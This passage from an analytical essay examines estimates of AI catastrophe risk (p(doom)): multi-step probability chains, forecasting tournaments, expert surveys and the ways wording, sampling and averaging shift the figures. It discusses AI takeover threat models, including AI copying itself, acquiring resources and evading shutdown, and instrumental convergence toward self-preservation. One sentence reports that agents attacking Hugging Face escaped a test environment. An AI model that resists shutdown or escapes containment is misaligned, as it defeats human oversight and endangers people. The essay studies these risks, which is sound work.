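- The world must leave room for a solution. For instance, a leading developer needs enough time to make its system safe, so its rivals must either be years behind or be cautious themselves.
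- Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment. They need to foresee every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organisation that builds AGI must use it well. Its managers need to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

If each group had a 50% chance of going right and the three were independent, humanity would have only a 12.5% chance of surviving. Soares recognises that this could be the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the steps are related, because a society able to solve one of these problems would probably be good at solving the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product, and adding steps to his list can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

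He doesn't think that chance is large, and cites the US government's mistakes during the COVID-19 pandemic. He considers it wishful thinking to expect people to respond sensibly to an early AI accident. Carlsmith is more hopeful about how people would respond. He notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have largely avoided human cloning. A series of increasingly serious AI failures might therefore lead to bans or international agreements. Much of the gap between 5% and 90% comes from disagreement about which of these precedents is the better guide.

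One reader objected that Soares relied on a premise he had not stated, that an early rogue AI would be sure to defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, replied that human reasoning is far from the limits of what is possible. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, surpassed 2,500 years of human study of the game after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that AI could quickly overtake humans in science through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. This argument is disjunctive, meaning only one of its parts has to be true. If there were five independent advantages, each 50% likely to be enough, the chance that at least one is enough would be 97%.

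These probabilities may also be correlated. If slow physical experiments limited every advantage equally, all five could fail together and the chance would be closer to 50%. Shared causes raise the overall probability when every step has to happen and lower it when any one step is enough, so treating steps as independent can make Carlsmith's estimate too low and Soares's too high.

### When each step is a range

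Someone unsure about a step may prefer to give a range. Bates used ranges to argue that AI risk is probably lower than most people who study it believe.

Suppose catastrophe takes two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. That gives four equally likely worlds, with risks of 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. The mean risk is 3.2%, but the median is under 1%. The most dangerous of the four worlds accounts for 84% of the total risk.

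The two averages differ because a high probability can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the total at 1.3%.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a chain adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When Bates asked the same people for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

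He then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, he multiplied a randomly chosen respondent's answer to the first question by another's answer to the second, and so on. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this technique in 2018 to study why humans have found no alien civilisations. In just over half of Bates's forecasts the risk was below 3%, but in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. To get his headline figure of 1.6%, he converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean of the odds (their average on a logarithmic scale) and converted the result back to a probability.

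Readers challenged the 1.6% figure in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay's Effective Altruism Forum version. The simple mean of the forecasts was 9.65%, six times as high. One reader pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points (0.076 × 0.35) to the overall chance of catastrophe, so it can't be 1.6%.

Another reader showed how acting on the lower average can go wrong. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so the overall chance is 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet makes $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of only about 9%, so someone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

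Bates replied that both averages were defensible and that the spread of results mattered more than either. But a p(doom) is one person's degree of belief across all the worlds that might be real, so the simple mean is the right average to use. Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower that mean, because when the steps' probabilities are drawn independently, the average of their products equals the product of their averages. Most of the drop from 18.7% to 9.65% seems to come from the kind of average Bates used. A reader noted that Bates had averaged the survey answers as odds, and that their simple averages would be lower.

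Bates acknowledges a more serious weakness. His method fails if the steps are related, because it combines different people's answers at random and so removes any connection between them. In the example of careless and careful worlds, it would turn the correct 27% back into less than 5%. A single careless or badly conditioned answer can also pull many of the artificial forecasts close to zero. The reader who raised this thought that a survey based on a disjunctive model would be just as unreliable, but would give too high a result.

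The spread can still be useful for planning. Bates compares it to buying a house with an apparent 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician wired it and 1% if he didn't. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. For AI, Bates thinks it would be most useful to find out whether humans could contain a system that was trying to disempower them.

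His survey partly supports this. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts put the chance that such a system would succeed at 76%, against 57% for the whole sample. Multiplying the experts' answers together gives a total of 29.6%, against 18.7% for the whole sample. Bates attributes almost all of this difference to the one step, but putting the experts' 76% into the full sample's chain raises its total only to 24.9%, which accounts for a little over half of the gap.

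### An adjustable tree

In May 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published an online tool that lets people enter their own probabilities. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, arrange them as a tree, which can include several routes to catastrophe. The first split is between worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely and worlds where it doesn't:

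P(catastrophe) = P(AI worlds) × P(catastrophe in AI worlds) + P(other worlds) × P(catastrophe in other worlds)

The tool splits the AI worlds three more times, by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, whether a single dangerous AI has an internal model of the danger, and whether that AI expects the danger to happen. The branches at each level are mutually exclusive, according to the second post in the series, so the tool can add their probabilities without counting any world twice.

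How much each entry affects the total depends on the user's other answers. Suppose someone thinks AI worlds are 80% likely and puts catastrophe at 20% in those worlds and 2% in the others. Her total is 16.4%. Raising the 20% to 30% would add 8 points to the total, but raising the 80% to 90% would add only 1.8. The tool does this calculation for every entry.

It can also compare two people by showing how much each person's total would change if they adopted the other's answer to one question. In the team's example, one user gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if several AIs are involved, and another gives 15%. Adopting the 15% would raise the first user's total by 2.2 points, which implies that this user sees about a 44% chance that several AIs will be involved. Agreeing on one answer can widen the overall disagreement if the person with the higher total had given the more optimistic answer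 to that question.

Users can also enter ranges. In the mode Herrington and colleagues recommend, the tool samples each range independently, so it has the same weakness as Bates's method when answers are related.

Some readers thought it made little difference whether an AI had an internal model of the danger, and wanted questions about the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a treaty. Herrington answered that "AI" also covers simple systems such as automated missile detectors, which can cause a disaster without such a model. *Are we locked into P(doom)?*, by a member of the project, describes a different version of the tree, which included questions about whether policy would favour AI development and whether the capacity for development would last. The member thought the answer to both was arguably already yes. A step that is certain doesn't change the final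 estimate, so asking about it doesn't help explain why people disagree.

### Robins's 2.76%

The blogger Liam Robins published a complete derivation in June 2025. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, starts from 11 claims collected by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on AI risk. Shapira holds that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them. Robins treated one claim as a duplicate and another as mostly irrelevant, and gave the rest a probability:

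- 15% that AGI will not arrive by 2040
- 30% that intelligence brings moral goodness
- 20% that humans would identify and stop a misaligned AGI
- 50% that AI will not try to conquer the universe
- 20% that people can solve the alignment of superintelligence
- 80% that a good future follows if they do
- 1% each that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, that it won't be a physical threat, and that an unaligned superintelligence would spare humanity

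Unaligned AI causes doom only if every claim except the one about a good future is false. The chance of that is about 18% (0.85 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.99³). Robins also allows for a bad future after alignment succeeds, which brings the total probability of doom in his flowchart to 30.63%.

He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials did not seem worried. The result was 2.76%.

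The superforecaster adjustment matters most. Without it, the estimate would be 13.8%. One reader noticed that the three adjustments would reduce the estimate to 9% even if every step in the chain were certain.

Robins called the adjustments Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability. Multiplying the odds by the same three factors gives 3.8%, and there is no 9% ceiling. The adjustments probably also overlap, since superforecasters would already have accounted for failed predictions of doom. Another reader pointed out that the superforecasters' figure of 0.12% came from a 2023 study that deliberately recruited people sceptical of AI risk.

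In 2026 Robins called this way of adjusting his estimate a mistake and switched to a weighted average. He gave 40% of the weight to his own estimate, which had reached 42.2%, and 60% to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. The result was 17.4%, and most of the increase came from the new way of combining the figures.

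## Beliefs that separate high estimates from low ones

Robins averaged his own estimate with the superforecasters' much lower one without settling which was nearer the truth. To find out why such estimates differ, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two long debates between people with high and low estimates, in 2022 and 2023. Participants in both mostly kept their original views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, proposes the explanation that many AI experts who aren't worried don't know the arguments for worrying.

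### Four outlooks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think training would give a superhuman AI goals nobody chose, and that such an AI would be able to defeat humanity. Its developers would therefore have to solve alignment before they could learn from a serious failure. Soares, who puts the chance of ruin above 90%, doubts they will.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei agree that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity. All three signed a statement in May 2023 saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether people can learn to control such systems in time. Amodei runs a company that builds frontier AI, which would be hard to defend if he thought catastrophe was as likely as Soares does.

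Yann LeCun puts the probability below 1%. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, and that engineers will choose the goals of the systems they build. He therefore rejects an earlier premise of Hinton's argument, that advanced AI is likely to have drives that conflict with what people want.

Many superforecasters give equally low figures for a different reason. Those in the institute's 2023 debate mostly expected AI to become very powerful this century, but they disagree with Hinton about whether it could wipe out humanity by 2100.

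Published summaries of these positions can be rough. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives LeCun's estimate as 0% and Hinton's as about 50%, although the press has usually reported Hinton's as 10–20%.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT, the first of the institute's two debates, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and refined both by discussing them with a team.

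The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts made in 2022. For dates after 2030, it therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters and scored higher the closer they came. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

The table shows the median answers on AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000.

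| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe is just under six times as high. The groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share.

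The debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants and despite financial incentives to persuade others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the tournament, also reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

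Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. This could reflect better judgement, but the superforecasters scored higher because they were good at predicting one another's answers. They are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may just know what their colleagues think.

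The debate may also have been poor. One participant described being on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted calls instead. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### The 2023 debate

The institute responded to these complaints with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues selected 22 people for their opposing views. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had argued well for their forecasts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute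 expected each of them to give more than 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material and debated on a forum. Every two weeks, participants had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also questioned AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

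Everyone in the Forecasting Research Institute's study forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes futures in which AI takes control but many people survive. One reader of the institute's summary, who otherwise shared the concerned group's outlook, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

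From start to end, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' final estimates still didn't overlap, as the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. Robins first used the sceptics' 0.12% to adjust his own estimate.

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were reacting to AI after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

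Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their descriptions of their opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. The sceptics even credited the other side with an argument it had rarely used, that an outcome this bad justifies great caution even if it is unlikely. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says he has no evidence that participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours each.

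### The search for cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate. The institute wanted questions about events that people could check by 2030. Staff and participants proposed about 250 questions. The institute collected forecasts that took ten minutes each on 33 of them, and forecasts that took an hour each on four questions.

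A crux is useful only if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates must average 20% (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7%), because otherwise she should already have changed her mind. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance that new evidence will take her above 1%.

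The table gives median answers for seven of the events, all but the last with a deadline of 2030. The figures in the two right-hand columns can be compared with the initial medians, which were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event | Chance of event (concerned) | Chance of event (sceptics) | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens (concerned) | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens (sceptics) |
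|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Most people who have studied alignment accept a solution in principle | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
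| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |

The question in the first row narrowed the disagreement most. It concerns whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body will find such abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If the assessors find these abilities, the gap between the two will grow from 22.7 points to about 30, because the concerned participant's estimate will rise much more than the sceptic's. If they don't, the gap will shrink to about 19 points. Averaged over both possibilities, it narrows by about one percentage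 point, or 5%.

Most of that convergence would come from concerned participants becoming less worried after several years without bad news. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped a test environment, which is a related ability, but the question requires assessors to find all three.

Some popular topics had no effect on the median participant's estimate in either group. These included whether American economic growth averages 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government makes companies test AI before they release it.

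A 5% reduction in the gap is an estimate for one question. The institute asked about each event separately, so several events together might close more of the gap, and there may be better questions that nobody thought of.

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The median sceptic would move to 1% if the superforecasters' median reached 5%, but wouldn't move if alignment researchers halved their estimates. The same change by alignment researchers would cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 6%. Participants may defer to their friends, or they may assume that colleagues they trust would change their minds only for a good reason. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely.

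### Familiarity with the arguments

Field ran a survey to test whether people dismiss AI risk because they haven't studied it. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 111 who responded, two-thirds were academics. He asked how well they knew certain concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements.

Field found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

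Most respondents knew little about instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas behind high estimates. It is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to hold tool views. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

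Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship that supported Field's work.

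He also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect on opinions, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. The 2023 debate was a much stronger test, and the sceptics' estimates stayed near 0.1% after they had learned the arguments. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some AI researchers have never worried about catastrophe, but it can't explain low estimates from people who have spent 80 hours on the subject.

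In the survey, safety researchers and academics disagreed more about whether humans could stop an AI that misbehaved than about whether AI would have dangerous drives of its own, which LeCun denies. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers agreed only slightly more than academics that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI (3.71 against 3.35), but they agreed far less that people can always turn AI off (1.29 against 2.93).

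### When powerful AI arrives

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive appears to explain only a small part of the difference between high and low estimates. Among attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the correlation between the expected date of AGI and the probability of catastrophe was only −0.25, even though someone who expects AGI in 2030 expects many more years of danger before 2100 than someone who expects it in 2090. Nearly all of those attendees work on existential risk, so expected dates might matter more in a wider group.

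The 2023 participants were a very diverse group, but they barely disagreed about when AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

Assuming that AGI arrives early doesn't remove the disagreement either. After the XPT, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI came by 2070. Superforecasters said 1% and AI experts said 6%. The same people had earlier put extinction from AI at 0.225% and 2%, so the ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six. Even that narrowing is doubtful, because the follow-up question didn't say that AI had to be the cause, and 1% and 6% were also the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause.

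The groups disagree much more about what happens after AI becomes powerful. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical as well as mental abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The sceptics also put the chance of 15% economic growth in any year before 2070 at 2%, against 43% in the concerned group.

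The two sides' estimates are much closer over a thousand years. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the millennium, about 2.3 points would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times their final estimate of existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore expect most of the danger to come after 2100, to take the milder forms, or both.

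### Alignment and the response to warnings

Both groups put the chance of a widely accepted solution to alignment by 2030 at 5%, but they disagree about how much it would matter. With such a solution, the median concerned participant would lower her estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, so she attributes nearly all the danger to unsolved alignment. The median sceptic wouldn't change her estimate. She may have thought catastrophe so unlikely for other reasons that a solution would make little difference. She may also have distrusted the panel that would decide whether the problem was solved, since the concerned team would choose it.

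The difficulty of alignment explains the gap between Soares and Hinton better than it explains the gap between Hinton and the superforecasters. People who already accept that AI could take over must still judge whether anyone will learn to control it first, whereas the sceptics of 2023 mostly doubted earlier steps in the argument.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether early accidents would lead people to act, and the concerned group seems to have been unsure too. In the ten-minute forecasts, the median participant put catastrophe at 37% if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events. In the hour-long forecasts on such events, the median was 17%. Such a disaster would show that AI was dangerous and poorly controlled, but it might also frighten governments into acting in time. With only 11 people in the group, the difference could also be chance.

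Sceptics expect society to respond. One complained that AI experts underestimate both how many safeguards there will be and how much an imperfect safeguard can help. But sceptics were not counting on early regulation. The median sceptic gave a 10% chance that the US government would by 2030 require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median concerned participant gave 80%. The concerned group gave a far higher probability of catastrophe despite expecting more government action.

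### The difficulty of killing everyone

Sceptics in both studies argued that even a hostile AI would struggle to kill every human, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. Some XPT participants replied that an AI could kill these people without hunting them, by using up resources that humans depend on or changing the environment to suit itself, for example by cooling the planet.

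In the 2023 study, the institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%, a difference of a factor of 32. Their final figures for existential catastrophe, 0.12% and 20%, differ by a factor of about 170. This rough comparison suggests that the difficulty of killing the survivors accounts for some of the disagreement, but that most of it is about whether AI would kill billions of people in the first place.

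In the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters seemed to have similar views of how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives 25% for the experts (3% out of 12%) and 18% for the superforecasters (0.38% out of 2.13%), though ratios of medians are only approximate.

The sceptics' median estimate would rise to 0.75% if a panel of top superforecasters concluded in 2030 that a technology capable of causing human extinction was more than 90% likely to exist by 2100.

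### Base rates and mechanisms

The remaining explanation is that the two sides reason differently about unprecedented events. The sceptics in the 2023 study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and predictions of disaster usually fail. One compared the case for AI risk to fears that computers would fail at the start of 2000. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps unless someone could point to a real example.

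Concerned participants expected humans to lose control if AI becomes much more capable than humans and pursues its own goals, whatever the historical record of other technologies. They also pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. One participant lowered her estimate during the project after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to compare AI to past technologies or to new species, which data on past technologies cannot settle.

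The XPT gives some evidence that general outlook matters. Participants with higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, which a general belief that the world is fragile would explain but views on AI alone would not. The experts and superforecasters were also furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, where both can draw on decades of experience.

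Demonstrations might partly persuade the sceptics where theory had not. The median sceptic would raise her estimate at least tenfold if an AI were found to have swung a democratic election on its own initiative, or if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people. Her new estimate would still be no higher than about 1.5%, which is below the lowest figure anyone in the concerned group gave at the end of the project.

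## What the numbers owe to wording, sampling and averaging

People with the same beliefs about AI can produce very different published probabilities, because the figures also depend on how researchers word the question, whom they ask and how they combine the answers. In one experiment, a new way of asking the question moved the public's median by a factor of about 600,000, far more than the factor of about 170 that separated the sceptics from the concerned group at the end of the 2023 debate.

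### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison with the XPT. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The institute then asked the same group again in a different format. It first showed them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

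Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2%. People see odds more often with lotteries and other rare events. But the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop. A better test would show some people rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and others common events as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a five).

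The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people who compare "1 in X" figures sometimes mistake a larger X for a larger risk. Some of the college graduates may have misread the scale this way.

The experiment did not include AI experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities or firmer views on the subject. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant something like 0.0001%. Someone who felt obliged to give a whole number would more naturally round 0.0001% to 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they meant tiny probabilities too. People who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of people who had thought little. If thinking more led people to see 5%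 as a mistake, the first group's answers should have been lower.

These are good reasons to think that researchers' 5% does not mean one in a million, but weaker evidence that it does not mean 1% or 2%.

### Versions of the same question

AI Impacts asked its extinction question in three versions, and the median answers to two of them were inconsistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances in general, but 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

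AI Impacts showed each person only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The difference could also be smaller than it looks, because people prefer round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

The answer options also affect the estimates people give. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 poll in which the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who believed the risk was one in a million had to choose a figure ten thousand times higher. The same poll labelled 2 in 10 a "slight possibility", so it would have recorded an estimate of 20% from a respondent who agreed with those words.

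Other polls of the public show how much the format and the summary statistic can matter. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites its earlier American poll, in which the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%.

| Poll of the public | Deadline for extinction from AI | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2100 | Percentage | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, follow-up | 2100 | 1-in-X, after examples | Median 1 in 30 million |
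| Rethink Priorities, earlier poll | 2100 | Percentage | Median about 15% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Within 50 years | Words | 46% said "not at all likely" |
| YouGov, 2023 | None | Words | 44% said "somewhat" or "very" likely |

The polls used different samples and deadlines, so wording can't explain all of these differences. Still, none of the results is a safe guide to how the public would answer if asked another way.

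A report can also misstate what a survey question asked. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then restored the original meaning after criticism from a blogger known as titotal. The expected share and the probability can differ widely. For example, an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero.

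### Who answers

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into safety work, the field will have 9 people who say 2% and 20 who say 30%. The median in the field will be 30%, compared with 2% among all 1,000 researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

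Safety researchers may still be right. They have also spent more time on the subject than most of their colleagues, and a survey of their opinions can't separate the effect of what they learned from the effect of who chose to join the field. Published lists of p(doom)s tend to leave out sceptics, because they rarely attend meetings about existential risk and are often reluctant to give a number.

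The XPT may have missed people at both ends of the range of opinion. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. If many people in both groups stayed out for these reasons, the real gap between superforecasters and experts is wider than the tournament measured.

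Non-response distorts surveys of AI researchers if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. In 2023 about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and half of the respondents put the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. If people with such views had been three times as likely to respond as everyone else, at 30% against 10%, only a quarter of the people contacted would have held them.

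AI Impacts has several reasons to doubt that the bias was this strong:

- The invitation did not mention risk. Only about 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at questions left without answering, and human extinction did not appear until the third page.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the missing people were all among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.
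- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore can't be the reason for that figure.

Some differences in response rates have the opposite effect. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

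People who disliked the questions could still have biased the results. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that several assumed people would build high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

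Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually answer requests from strangers. She suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were over-represented, and pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Adding those conferences might well lower the median, but a handful of refusals is too little evidence to estimate by how much.

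*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median estimate of 70% among attendees after a Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026. These respondents were self-selected in two ways, because they had chosen to attend and the results cover only the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. The results are good evidence that the event affected its audience, but they are a poor guide to how other people would respond.

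### Median, mean and geometric mean

Bates's method of averaging takes the geometric mean of the odds. For the five answers used earlier (1%, 4%, 10%, 20% and 90%), the result differs from both the median and the mean. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The five odds are about 0.010, 0.042, 0.111, 0.25 and 9. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives 0.16, which converts back to a probability of 0.16 ÷ 1.16, or about 14%.

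The table shows what happens to each average when one person gives a more extreme answer.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 4%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 10% | 25% | 13.8% |
| One in a million, 4%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| 1%, 4%, 10%, 20%, 99% | 10% | 26.8% | 20.5% |

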